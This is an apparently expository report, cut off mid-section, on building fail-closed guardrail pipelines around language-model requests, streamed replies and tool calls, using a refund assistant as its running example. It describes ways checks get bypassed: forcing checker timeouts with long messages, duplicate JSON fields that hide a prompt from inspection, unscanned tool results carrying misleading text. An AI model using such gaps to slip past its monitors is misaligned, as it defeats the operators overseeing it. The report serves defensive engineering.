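# Fail-closed check pipelines for language-model requests, streamed responses and tool calls

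## The four stages around a model call

A guardrail pipeline is the code around a call to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that controls what goes into the model and what comes out. It decides whether to process a request, checks the content, releases text or triggers actions, and keeps a log. These pipelines became more necessary once companies connected models to their own systems. A model with access to a payment service can spend money as well as embarrass its owner with what it writes, and much of what it reads comes from strangers.

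A check, or guardrail, is a piece of code or a second model that examines a request, a response or a proposed action and returns a verdict, usually allow, deny, redact or ask a person. A check can also time out, crash or return something unreadable, and such an error is not a verdict. When a required check gives no valid verdict, a fail-closed pipeline stops the action and a fail-open pipeline lets it go ahead unchecked. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes a product that offers both behaviors. The "Enforce" setting blocks the data when the guardrail itself has an error, while "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets it through.

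### What the application sends and what comes back

Applications reach a model through an API, a programming interface run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, a request specifies the model, a maximum answer length and a list of messages, and can include tool descriptions. The API keeps no memory between requests, so the application sends the full conversation every time, including earlier replies and tool results. A card number in a customer's first message is therefore sent to the provider again with her fifth. The application also assembles this history. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns need not come from the model, so the label "assistant" doesn't prove that the model wrote a message or that a check cleared it.

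The answer can come back whole or as a stream. A streamed response is a series of small named events over one open connection, each with a few characters of text. In an example in Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, "Okay", the comma after it and "let" arrive as three separate events. Errors can also occur mid-stream. If the provider's servers are overloaded, a non-streamed request fails at once with an error code, but a streamed response may break off after the user has read half a sentence.

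A tool call is a model's proposal to run a function that the developer has described to it. The model may answer a request with the function's name and a set of arguments. The application then runs the function, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives issuing a refund for a lost order as one example of what a tool might do. One response can hold several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does. In a stream the arguments arrive in fragments too, so an amount of 400 could look like 40 until the next event arrives. Anthropic suggests collecting the fragments and reading them after the event that closes the block.

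Because the model only proposes a tool call, a check can run before the call is executed. The application cannot always run this check itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tools, including web search and code execution, that run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished by the time the application sees the response. A check inside the application cannot stop such a call, so the application has to make its decision earlier, when it enables the tool.

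### Where a gateway sits

Many companies put their checks in a gateway, a server that passes calls between their applications and the model providers. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gives each user or team a key with its own models, budget and rate limits, applies content filters to requests and responses, and sends logs to outside monitoring tools. Microsoft describes its own AI gateway similarly, as a place to control access to models and moderate prompts.

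A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent (a model that works through tools) can produce an effect, and analyses which of them each kind of control would observe. By its analysis, a plain gateway is certain to check only one, the tool call sent over the network through the gateway. If the application starts a tool server as a local process, or opens its own connection to a payment service, the gateway is not involved. Five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper's test workload covered four of the paths, so much of the list rests on reasoning about designs.

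### Admission, inspection, commitment, record

What happens around a model call falls into four stages.

Admission takes a raw request with a claimed identity and either refuses it or passes it on as a request from a known caller within known limits. It checks identity, quota, size and format, and does not need to interpret the text. In LiteLLM's documented request path, for example, the gateway looks up the caller's key, first in a cache and then in the database, and compares current traffic with the rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. The request goes to the component that picks a provider only after these checks.

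Inspection takes one piece of content and returns a verdict. The content may be a prompt, part of the reply, a tool call with its arguments, or a tool's result. A redact verdict includes a changed version of the content, which replaces the original from then on. In TrueFoundry, a "validate" guardrail can only pass or block content, while a "mutate" guardrail can also rewrite it.

In the commitment stage, the pipeline acts on what the checks found. It takes the content and its verdict as input, and either produces an effect in the world or does nothing.

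The record stage collects facts from the other stages (who asked, which checks ran, what they returned, what happened next) and produces an audit entry. Although this stage is listed last, some entries must exist before the action they cover. For example, an intent record describes what the pipeline is about to do.

### The commit point

The commit point is the moment after which nobody can withdraw an effect. A check must finish before the commit point to prevent harm, because after that it can only report it. A conversation turn can have three kinds of commit point.

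The earliest irreversible step is sending the prompt to an outside provider. To save time, TrueFoundry validates the input while the model request is already under way and cancels the request if validation fails. LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* describes a similar mode, which sends the request to the model and the checking service in parallel and holds back only the response. This works well against attempts to talk the model into misbehaving, because nobody has seen the answer yet. It doesn't prevent a card number from leaking, because the provider already has the number and cancelling the request saves only the cost of the answer. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* also warns developers that blocking works reliably in parallel mode, but a check's edits may not be applied before the request is sent.

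Text commits when it reaches the user, because the gateway can't take it back. The gateway has the whole text of an unstreamed reply before sending any of it, so it can still refuse to pass it on. In a streamed reply, each event commits its piece of the text separately, unless the gateway uses hold-back, which means buffering the text until a check has cleared it.

A tool call commits when the tool changes something, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. TrueFoundry treats tool calls more strictly than prompts, and its gateway runs a tool only after every pre-tool check has passed. A refund can sometimes be clawed back, but that is a new action with its own risks. Tools that only look up information change nothing outside the system, but their results go into the next prompt and can influence what the model does.

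### A damaged order and a $40 refund

One example is a customer-service assistant that can answer questions and issue refunds. All its model requests and tool calls go through one gateway. When a customer writes about a damaged order, the turn proceeds as follows.

1. The customer writes that order 1182 arrived damaged. The application builds a request from her message, the earlier conversation and the description of the refund tool.
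2. The gateway admits the request: the key is valid, the quota has room, and size and format are in order.
3. Checks inspect the prompt and allow it.
4. The gateway sends the prompt to the provider. *Commit point: the prompt has left.*
5. The provider streams back an apology and a promise to look into a refund. Checks inspect the text, and the gateway releases it. *Commit point: the customer has read it.*
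6. The same stream continues with a tool call, issue_refund(order 1182, $40). The application collects the fragments until the call is complete.
7. Checks inspect the complete call and allow it.
8. The application sends the call through the gateway to the refund tool, which pays out $40. *Commit point: the money has moved.*
9. The tool returns a result, and checks inspect it.
10. The application sends a second request with the whole conversation and the tool's result. This request passes through steps 2 to 4 like the first.
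11. The provider streams a closing sentence. Checks inspect it and the gateway releases it, as in step 5.

The pipeline writes audit entries from step 2 onwards. If the application already has the order number for the chat, it can supply the number itself, as OpenAI recommends, so the model has one fewer argument to get wrong.

One customer message led to two admissions, six inspections and five commitments. None of the inspections makes another redundant. The prompt in step 3 may be a harmless complaint, and the call in step 7 may be a $4,000 refund. The result in step 9 comes from outside the conversation and may contain another customer's address or text written to mislead the model.

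Microsoft builds this repetition into Foundry, its platform for models and agents, which can scan at four "intervention points": user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are in preview and available only for agents. In an example from the documentation, an agent's guardrail scans user input and final output for violent content, but not tool calls or tool responses. These go unscanned whatever guardrail the underlying model has, because the agent's guardrail fully replaces the model's. The same configuration around the refund assistant would cover steps 3, 5 and 11 but not steps 7 and 9.

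Tools that change something need at least one check before the call. By the time the final reply is ready, step 8 is over and the $40 has gone. A check just before the final reply is still a good way to judge that reply, because it can take in the whole run, with all its tool calls and results, and detect connections that a check on one call would miss. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, gives accumulated delay as one reason to concentrate on that single point. Each check takes time, and an agent may call dozens of tools in one turn.

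### Different names for the same stages

The four stages are a way to describe these systems. No standard defines them, and products name and divide them differently. *AgentDoG 1.5* surveyed agent frameworks and found that the hooks they offer developers, the points where outside code can intervene, vary significantly. The table shows how three products that check the same four kinds of content differ. MCP, which appears in some of the names, is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tool servers. The tool modes in the last row come from LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*.

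| Product | Prompt | Reply | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | User input | Output | Tool call | Tool response |
| TrueFoundry | LLM Input | LLM Output | MCP Pre Tool | MCP Post Tool |
| LiteLLM | pre_call, during_call | post_call | pre_mcp_call, during_mcp_call | post_mcp_call |

Other sources divide the checks differently. IBM's *MCP Security Hooks* lists eight hook points for tool traffic, with separate ones for a web request's headers before and after forwarding. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, uses two groups. Input guardrails cover user messages, tool results and stored memory, and output guardrails cover replies and tool calls, so a refund call and its result fall into different groups. Aperture, a gateway from the networking company Tailscale, sorts its hooks by timing. Some make the gateway wait and can block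 or modify, while others run in the background after the response and can only observe and log. In this report's terms, the hooks that make the gateway wait belong to inspection, and most of the background hooks belong to record.

A product's name for a check does not always show whether the check runs before or after the commit point. LiteLLM's during_call is an inspection that should run before the commitment but runs at the same time. Its post_call mode is an inspection when the reply is unstreamed. When the reply is streamed, custom checks in that mode run by default after the customer has received everything, so they belong to the record stage, and LiteLLM calls them "audit-only".

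Audit entries have no standard format either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and lists a unified trace format among the field's open challenges.

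## What happens when a check cannot answer

In the refund turn, every check returned a verdict. Suppose instead that at step 7 the gateway sends the refund call to a checking service and gets nothing it can use. This can happen in five ways:

- The service takes longer than the gateway will wait.
- The check crashes with an exception.
- The reply is malformed, for example half a JSON document or a word outside the agreed list.
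- The gateway can't reach the service at all.
- The check runs normally but can't read the content, as when a text filter receives a scanned receipt.

A deny verdict means that the check examined the call and found a problem, so sending the same call again should give the same result. After a timeout on a refund call, nobody knows whether the refund is proper, and a retry may well settle it. A customer whose refund was denied needs a reason, while one whose check timed out needs a retry or help from a person, and somebody has to repair the service.

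Software that confuses a check's denial with its failure to answer can let unsafe prompts through. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, integrates with Model Armor, Google's screening service for prompts and responses. The integration's `fail_open` flag applies *after* Model Armor has reported a prompt as unsafe. With the flag on, the code logs a warning and continues with the prompt. An operator who turns it on to keep an application running during an outage therefore also lets through prompts that Model Armor has flagged.

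### How "no violation found" becomes permission

Whether a failed check stops the refund often depends on the value that the code starts from. Here is a natural way to write step 7:

```
violation = False
try:
    if check(call) == "deny":
        violation = True
except Exception:
    log("check failed")

if not violation:
    run(call)
```

A timeout, a crash and a lost connection all end up in the `except` branch, which the developer sensibly added so that a broken check wouldn't bring down the whole application. The branch writes a log line and leaves `violation` at False, so the refund goes out. A malformed reply, such as an empty string, also lets the refund through because it isn't equal to "deny", and it doesn't produce a log line. A legitimate verdict that the developer forgot to handle has the same effect. If the check returns "ask a person", the code pays the refund without human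 review.

The fail-closed version starts from the opposite value:

```
cleared = False
try:
    if check(call) == "allow":
        cleared = True
except Exception:
    log("check failed")

if cleared:
    run(call)
```

Now only one result leads to a payment, and everything else stops the call, including verdicts that nobody has written a branch for yet.

The second version still doesn't help with unreadable content. A text filter that receives a scanned receipt may extract an empty string, find nothing wrong with it and return a valid "allow". The component that extracts the text therefore has to raise the error. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes this arrangement. When the gateway can't parse a request body, or a tool's result isn't the JSON it expects, it raises an "unscannable_body" failure for every check, even local checks that never call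 a service.

The same mistake can occur in a configuration file. An example in Traefik Labs' *Parallel LLM Guard* uses Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and blocks a request if the classifier's reply contains the word "unsafe". A network error would stop the request, because Traefik treats errors separately. But a reply that arrives empty or garbled doesn't contain "unsafe", so the rule would let the request through. Checking that the reply contains "safe" wouldn't work either, because "unsafe" contains "safe". The rule would have to require that the whole reply be "safe".

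Model Armor uses separate fields to record whether any filter matched (filterMatchState) and whether all, some or none of the filters ran (invocationResult), according to Google Cloud's reference. Google Cloud explains NO_MATCH_FOUND as "input passed all filters", but that is true only if every filter ran. TrueFoundry blocks content when filterMatchState contains MATCH_FOUND, and Bifrost, another gateway, allows content unchanged when Model Armor returns no match. Either rule is fail-closed only if the gateway also confirms that invocationResult is SUCCESS.

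### Fail-safe defaults

The second version of the code follows the principle of "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions.

Their main argument is that mistakes are easier to discover in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that excludes people. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal. For example, if the developer mistypes "allow" as "alow" in the second version of the refund code, no customer gets a refund and the support team hears about it within the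 hour. If the developer mistypes "deny" as "dney" in the first version, every refund goes out and the system looks healthy until somebody audits the payments.

A second principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a checking service is most likely to be missing. A gateway that accepts traffic before it has loaded its rules breaks the principle for the first few seconds after each restart. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise skepticism about saving time by remembering an earlier check's result. For example, a stored "allow" for a refund on order 1182 is out of date once the assistant has paid the refund, and reusing it while the service is down could let the assistant pay again. A safe default does not protect routes that no check covers, so testing has to find those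 routes.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public list of types of software flaw, includes failing open as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". According to MITRE, the usual motive is to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. One consequence is that administrators believe a protection is active when it isn't. MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended recipient. If an attacker floods its address table, the switch may start sending traffic to everyone, including the attacker.

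It is unclear how common the flaw is. MITRE says design problems of this kind rarely become public, because they're hard to fix. GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 129 reported vulnerabilities, but only includes those that someone has given this label. One report from June 2026 concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose code for a chat platform could "fall open" when a message arrived without its channel type. GitHub withdrew that report because it duplicated another.

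In 2025, the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of security risks in web applications, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (Secure Code Warrior, *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, 2025). MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* maps 24 weaknesses to it, and several fit the first version of the refund code. "Detection of Error Condition Without Action" describes the `except` branch that only writes a log line. "Unexpected Status Code or Return Value" covers the malformed reply, and "Missing Default Case in Multiple Condition Expression" resembles the forgotten "ask a person". The category also includes error messages that reveal sensitive information, so a refusal shouldn't show the customer the crash's internal details. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* lists failing closed as one of the remedies.

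### Kubernetes and Envoy make the choice explicit

Operators of ordinary servers faced this decision before language models came along, and two common tools turned it into a named setting.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can call an outside service, known as an admission webhook, before it creates or changes anything. If the call hits an error or times out, Kubernetes rejects the change when the webhook's failurePolicy is "Fail" and lets it go ahead when the policy is "Ignore". The default was "Ignore" in the beta version of the interface and is "Fail" in the stable version.

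Envoy, a proxy that many gateways build on, can call an external service to authorize a request. If that service doesn't respond, Envoy rejects the request unless the operator has set failure_mode_allow to true. The operator can also have Envoy add a header to requests it lets through this way, so the application behind it can detect that the check failed. Envoy's rate-limiting filter, by default, lets traffic through when the rate-limit service is down. The difference is reasonable because a missed rate limit usually adds some load, while a missed authorization can expose somebody's account.

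In both tools an actual denial still stops the request when the operator has chosen to ignore errors. LangChain's flag lacks that property.

### What current products do

Several large products fail open, and some give the operator no setting to change it.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, passes prompts and replies through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the normal success code, 200, and in Microsoft's example the finish reason is "length", which replies that passed the filters can also have. The failure appears as an error inside the content_filter_results object, with the code content_filter_error and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft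 advises developers to check for this error. An application that reads only the finish reason will miss it and show the customer an unfiltered reply. If the application instead waits for the whole reply before showing any of it, it can check for the error and discard the unfiltered text.

According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google's platform for Gemini models also skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. In blocking mode, administrators' mistakes tend to be visible because the platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota, and a request fails if it reaches a region where its Model Armor template doesn't exist. The integration can't screen documents such as PDFs, so developers have to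 send them to Model Armor separately.

When a request names a Model Armor template, the platform ignores Gemini's own configurable safety filters. Google Cloud doesn't describe those filters coming back if the platform then skips Model Armor, so a cautious developer would assume that neither will run. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful response without a block signal doesn't prove that screening took place, and recommends turning on logging to track skipped checks.

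Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, offers checks that an application calls before each model request. The company's *Set up guards* gives a default timeout of five seconds. If a check has not answered by then, the application proceeds with the model call unless failOpen is set to false.

The same product fails closed when it stores conversations. If the storage option is on, the server removes sensitive text from each conversation before saving it. If the server can't load its redaction rules, it uses the last set it loaded. If it has no earlier set, it rejects the record with a retryable error rather than store unredacted text. The same redaction rule can therefore fail open when text goes to the model provider and closed when it goes to Grafana's own database. This is probably because a delay of a few minutes matters less for a stored record than for a customer waiting for a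 response. For privacy, though, the default seems backwards, because the company can delete a card number from its own database far more easily than from the provider's.

AISIX changed the default for its `fail_open` setting from true to false in version 0.11.0, so the gateway now blocks a request if a check can't complete. Checks that call an outside service have a separate `output_fail_open` setting for replies, also false by default. If an operator turns either setting on, the gateway records each bypass with its cause, such as `lakera_timeout` for a timeout at the checking service Lakera. Operators can set an alert on these records, which reduces the risk of unnoticed failures.

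When AISIX is holding back a streamed reply for an output check, it refuses any reply that contains nothing it can scan, regardless of the fail_open setting. API7 explains that following fail_open here would release text the gateway is holding and has never scanned. AISIX also refuses a reply, again regardless of fail_open, when it can't write a redaction back into the text, because it would otherwise release the words the check flagged for removal. A separate setting covers replies that are too long for the buffer.

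In AISIX's monitor mode, checks record what they would have blocked without blocking it. If a checking service is unreachable, the request goes through. But the gateway still refuses a request body it can't read, which could surprise an operator. This happens because monitor mode only stops a check's verdict from blocking a request, and an unreadable body gets no verdict. Upgrading could also surprise an operator. On older versions, `fail_open` had no effect on the built-in keyword and personal-data checks, so an operator could have left it set to `true` without consequence. After the upgrade, that setting makes those checks fail open on unreadable content.

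An empty bypass record doesn't guarantee that a check read every byte. For some responses, including those from batch jobs, AISIX scans only the bytes it can decode. If some bytes don't decode, it neither refuses the response nor records a bypass.

Traefik's gateway runs several checks at the same time. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines* reports that operators can classify each check as critical or optional. If a critical check fails, the gateway blocks the request and cancels the other checks. If an optional check fails, the gateway only logs it. Traefik Labs' documentation describes stricter behavior, in which any error in any check cancels the rest and returns an "internal server error". Its list of configuration options has no field for marking a check optional. Operators may want to test the distinction on the version they run before relying on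 it.

### The cost in refused requests

Failing closed has a price, and part of it is easy to calculate. Suppose each required check depends on its own service, each service returns a valid verdict 99.9% of the time, and the services fail independently. The probability that *n* checks all return a verdict is 0.999ⁿ. The refund turn has six inspections:

0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994

If a turn needs verdicts from six services that each answer 99.9% of the time and fail independently, about 99.4% of turns get all six. The gateway refuses the other 0.6%, although no check has found a violation. If the failures come as outages, each service is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and at least one of the six is down for a little over four hours. Running the checks in parallel shortens the customer's wait but doesn't reduce the refusals, because every check still has to return. Agents that use many tools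 are affected more often. With 60 checks in a run, nearly 6% of runs have at least one failed check.

The calculation holds only if the six inspections fail independently. If they all go to one service that is either up or down, they fail together, and the gateway refuses closer to 0.1% of turns.

If the pipeline fails open, those six turns in a thousand proceed with at least one check missing. Many companies would accept that risk if the turns came from a random sample of customers, since most would be ordinary complaints about damaged parcels. But an attacker who discovers that a very long message makes the check time out can send one every time, and nearly all of that person's requests will then go unchecked.

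### Arguments against failing closed

Besides the 0.6%, a required check adds a component that can take down the service and that the company may not control. If an outside vendor runs the checking service, the vendor's outages also take down the company's service. In Kubernetes, for example, a webhook with the "Fail" policy can block the creation of the processes needed to restart it, and the cluster can't recover until somebody intervenes by hand.

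Failing closed also gives attackers a new target. If one strange message can crash a check that all customers share, one person can stop refunds for everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder would count this as a security problem too, since their three kinds of violation include preventing an authorized user from using the system. The severity depends on how far the crash spreads. If the message crashes only the process that handles it, only the attacker's own refund is blocked. MITRE recommends this kind of isolation as a mitigation for CWE-636, dividing a system so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the whole.

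The objection to failing closed is most serious where a refusal can hurt someone. Suppose a person writes to a crisis line while the check for self-harm content is down. An error message may seriously harm that person, but so may the model's unchecked reply, since the check was there to catch harmful replies to people in that state. This suggests that the designer should have given the system another option.

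Finally, a team that has been woken three times because a failed check blocked all traffic may well switch the check off, and then every request goes through unchecked.

### Making failures rarer and less harmful

Redundancy makes refusals much rarer. If each service has two independent copies, each available 99.9% of the time, both will be down at once one time in a million. Six such pairs would cause about six refusals per million turns. But real copies usually share code and configuration, so a message that crashes one will probably crash the other. Redundancy therefore protects much better against broken hardware and lost connections than against hostile input.

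Without a **deadline**, a fail-closed gateway leaves the customer waiting when a check doesn't answer. An example in Traefik Labs' documentation sets a 30-second timeout and two retries, which could mean a minute and a half if each attempt runs to its limit. A short deadline leaves time to try something else, but every check that misses it counts as a failure, even if the service is healthy. If the deadline cuts off the slowest 1% of each check's calls, a gateway that runs six checks refuses almost 6% of turns. Operators have to measure how long their checks take before choosing a deadline.

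**A local fallback** is a simpler check that runs inside the gateway, so it doesn't depend on a network connection. AISIX's keyword and personal-data checks work this way, as does the pattern-matching guard that Help Net Security describes for Traefik, which runs in under a millisecond. Pattern matching can find a card number but can't detect a customer manipulating the assistant, so for prompts the fallback is weaker than the check it replaces. For the refund, it may be nearly as good. A few lines of code can confirm that order 1182 belongs to this customer, that nobody has refunded it yet, and that $40 is no more than she paid. A company might reasonably accept these checks alone for small refunds during an outage.

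**A fixed answer** needs no check because it is written in advance, not produced by a model. On the crisis line, it would give the number of a phone line staffed by people. In the refund chat, it could tell the customer that her request has been saved and a colleague will handle it today. The wording should fit the cause of the refusal. Traefik lets operators replace a refusal with a normal-looking response, and its example text is "Your request was flagged for safety." That would be false after a timeout, when nothing has been flagged. Traefik documents the custom text only for blocks, and errors still return the server error. Programs also need a way to tell a fixed answer from a real one. On routes that follow OpenAI's format, AISIX gives its refusals of unreadable content the code "guardrail_unavailable", so an application can offer a retry instead of accusing the user.

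The most useful response is to stop choosing one policy for the whole pipeline. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter by and insiders may use in an emergency. The door has a different rule for each direction. An assistant can have a different rule for each action, depending mainly on whether anyone can undo it and how much harm it could do. One possible policy for the refund assistant is:

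| Action | Can someone undo it? | If the check gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt to the provider | No | Use the local check for card numbers, and send only if it allows |
| Look up the status of order 1182 | It changes nothing | Go ahead and record the missing check |
| Show the customer the model's text | No, though a correction can follow | Show a fixed answer |
| Pay $40 | Only with another transaction | Don't pay, and pass the case to a person |
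| Give the refund tool's result to the model | The payment has already happened | Withhold the text, but tell the model that the payment went through |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Suppose the refund tool pays the $40 and then the check on its result fails. A simple fail-closed gateway withholds the result and reports an error. AISIX, for example, returns blocked tool results to the agent as tool output marked as an error, so that the agent can adapt. But an agent that sees an error may request the refund again, and the customer then gets $80. Failing closed after the commit point keeps the result from the model but can't undo the payment, so the error has to make clear that the tool has already run.

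Azure OpenAI and the Gemini integration have fixed behavior when a check returns no result, so the application has to add its own rules around them. AISIX lets an operator attach checks to particular tool servers, so a fail-closed check can cover the refund server while a fail-open one covers the order lookup.

### When the check returns the wrong verdict

Failing closed only protects against missing verdicts. If a check examines a fraudulent refund and returns "allow", the pipeline still pays it. Wrong verdicts are probably the larger problem for most systems. Suppose a check misses one fraudulent call in ten and is unavailable one time in a thousand. Of 1,000 fraudulent calls, the check wrongly allows about 100, while failing closed stops about one that would otherwise get through during an outage.

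The case for failing closed is stronger if attackers can cause the outage themselves, because they can then get as many fraudulent requests as they like past a check that fails open. Failing closed prevents this, but it doesn't make a poor check any better at recognizing fraud.

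## The order of checks before the model is called

In steps 2 and 3 of the refund turn, the gateway admitted the request and checks inspected the prompt. In practice, each step is a series of smaller checks. Some must run in a particular order because a later check relies on an earlier one. The order of the rest affects only cost and delay.

### Admission, step by step

The gateway first identifies the caller, because the caller's identity determines which limits and checks apply. According to API7, operators of AISIX can attach a guardrail to one caller's key, one team or one model. The caller's key normally travels in a header of the web request, so the gateway can verify it before reading the message.

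The next check is a size limit. Most checks take longer on longer text, so a deadline is hard to keep unless the text has a maximum length. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber in which a small language model decides whether a message falls within an agent's job. About 2.1% of production prompts exceed the length the classifier accepts, and the system rejects them before they use any GPU time.

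The gateway then parses the request once into a fixed form, so that every later check reads the same input. DefenseClaw, a guardrail from Cisco, starts with a stage called "Normalize", which has one millisecond to turn the raw input into valid UTF-8 text of bounded size.

Once the gateway knows the caller and the requested model, it can select the rules, and it should keep that version of them until the request is finished. Otherwise, if an operator publishes new rules during a request, the gateway could check the prompt under the old policy and the reply under the new one. At Uber, publishing a policy copies its lists of allowed and blocked topics into a snapshot that later edits don't change, and the system logs the policy version with each decision. DefenseClaw keeps its rules read-only during an inspection and loads updates between inspections. This keeps the rules consistent within one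 inspection, but a request has at least two, one for the prompt and one for the reply. If the version is fixed for the whole request, an emergency rule doesn't reach requests already under way, so a pipeline also needs a stop switch that it reads before every commitment.

Errors in selecting the rules can be hard to notice. For example, AISIX selects model guardrails by the model the caller named. If an operator attaches a keyword check to model *m* and later adds *m* to a group *g*, a request addressed to *g* skips the check even when the gateway sends it to *m*.

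Finally, the gateway reserves money for the request. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes. The gateway calculates the maximum cost from the prompt length and the maximum answer length, so this step follows parsing. Suppose a team has $1.00 left and ten requests arrive together, each costing up to $0.30. If the gateway only compares each request with the balance, all ten pass and the team may spend $3.00. If it subtracts $0.30 from the balance as it admits each request, only three pass. The gateway returns any unused money when the answer is complete, or the whole amount if a later check denies the request before the model call.

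Admission refuses some requests, so an audit record has to open before these steps if it is to include them.

### Why the inspected bytes must be the forwarded bytes

A verdict applies only to the text the check read. If the gateway forwards something else, the provider receives unchecked content even though every check returned "allow".

Duplicate fields in JSON, the format of most API requests, can cause the gateway to check a different conversation from the one the model receives. Suppose an attacker sends a request with two fields named "messages", one harmless and one not. Some parsers keep the first field and others keep the last, so the gateway may check the harmless one while the provider passes the other to the model. The gateway can prevent this by building the outgoing request from the parsed form instead of forwarding the original bytes.

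A check can also miss a field. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes a LiteLLM flaw involving the `prompt` argument of its completions interface. Administrators believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active, but no input validation runs. Red Hat classes this as a problem of confidence in the controls because the flaw doesn't let an attacker run code or extract data.

Invalid encoding creates a similar gap, because a check may read a repaired version of the text while the provider receives the original. If a text prompt sent with an audio file or an image to be edited isn't valid UTF-8, AISIX refuses the request before any guardrail runs, regardless of the operator's setting for failed checks.

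Content that a prompt only references is harder to check. A prompt may contain a link to an image, which the check and the provider download separately, so the server can send them different pictures. It may also contain the ID of a file that the application uploaded earlier. AISIX runs no guardrails on its file routes and doesn't mark the omission in the usage record, so the model may read unchecked text unless something else has screened the file.

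Sometimes the gateway can read the text but can't change it. Anthropic's models can return signed blocks of reasoning, which the application sends back with the next request. If a check finds a card number that should be masked in such a block, AISIX forwards the block unchanged, because an edit would invalidate the signature. On the route for OpenAI's Responses API, AISIX can mask the readable summary of the model's reasoning but forwards an encrypted copy unchanged. In both cases, API7 advises blocking such content if it must not reach the provider.

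### Which check should run first

Inspecting one prompt may involve several checks, some of which take much more time or compute than others. If one denial stops the request, the pipeline can skip the remaining checks after the first denial. For checks that only allow or deny, the order doesn't change the outcome, because a request passes only if all of them allow it. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) makes the same point about database filters that run a language model on each row.

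Let *c*ᵢ be the cost of check *i* and *r*ᵢ the share of requests it rejects. The pipeline runs check *i* only if every earlier check has allowed the request. If the checks are independent, the expected cost is:

Σ cᵢ × Π (1 − rⱼ), where the product covers every check *j* that runs before *i*

To find the cheapest order, take two neighbouring checks, A and B, and swap them. The swap doesn't affect the checks before them. It doesn't affect the checks after them either, because a request has to pass both A and B to get that far. For a request that reaches the pair, the expected costs are:

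- A first: c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B
- B first: c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A

Subtracting c_A + c_B from both leaves −r_A × c_B and −r_B × c_A. A should therefore go first when r_A × c_B is larger than r_B × c_A, that is, when c_A/r_A is smaller than c_B/r_B. In any order that breaks this rule, swapping some pair of adjacent checks saves money, so the cheapest order runs the checks by increasing *c*/*r*.

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) give this proof in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* and compare the rule with two simpler ones in 500 simulated pipelines. Neither running the least resource-intensive filter first nor running the most selective filter first ever beat it, and the second was sometimes very resource-intensive. The simulated filters rejected 30% of items on average, far more than a guardrail should reject on ordinary traffic. Both the proof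 and the simulation assume that filters are independent, so the simulation doesn't show how the rule performs when they overlap.

The rule is much older. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) describes versions of it for database queries and for finding faulty components, and calls the ordering problem solved "only when given exact values" for costs and selectivities. Guardrail operators rarely have exact values, partly because rejection rates change when an attack starts. Checks also tend to catch the same requests, so the relevant rate for each check is how often it rejects the requests that reach it, which may be much lower than its rejection rate for requests in general.

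Take three invented checks:

| Check | Cost | Rejects | *c*/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | 1 ms | 1% | 100 |
| Classifier | 40 ms | 5% | 800 |
| Model judge | 400 ms | 8% | 5,000 |

In the recommended order, the average is 1 + 0.99 × 40 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 400 ≈ 417 ms. In the reverse order, it is 400 + 0.92 × 40 + 0.92 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 438 ms. The best order is 21 ms, or about 5%, faster than the worst.

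Reordering the checks saves time only on requests that the pipeline refuses. A request that passes, as about 87% do here, must go through all three checks, which takes 441 ms in any order. If rejection rates were ten times lower, which may be closer to a shop's normal traffic, the difference between the best and worst order would shrink to about 2 ms.

The order of the checks matters more during an attack. If the pattern match flags half of all incoming requests as part of a flood, the average time in the recommended order falls to about 211 ms, and the company pays for half as many model judgments.

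### Running checks at the same time

Running the checks in parallel helps the customers who pass. They wait only for the slowest check, at the price of starting the expensive check on requests that a cheap one would have refused. For the same three checks, and assuming that the pipeline waits for every check it has started:

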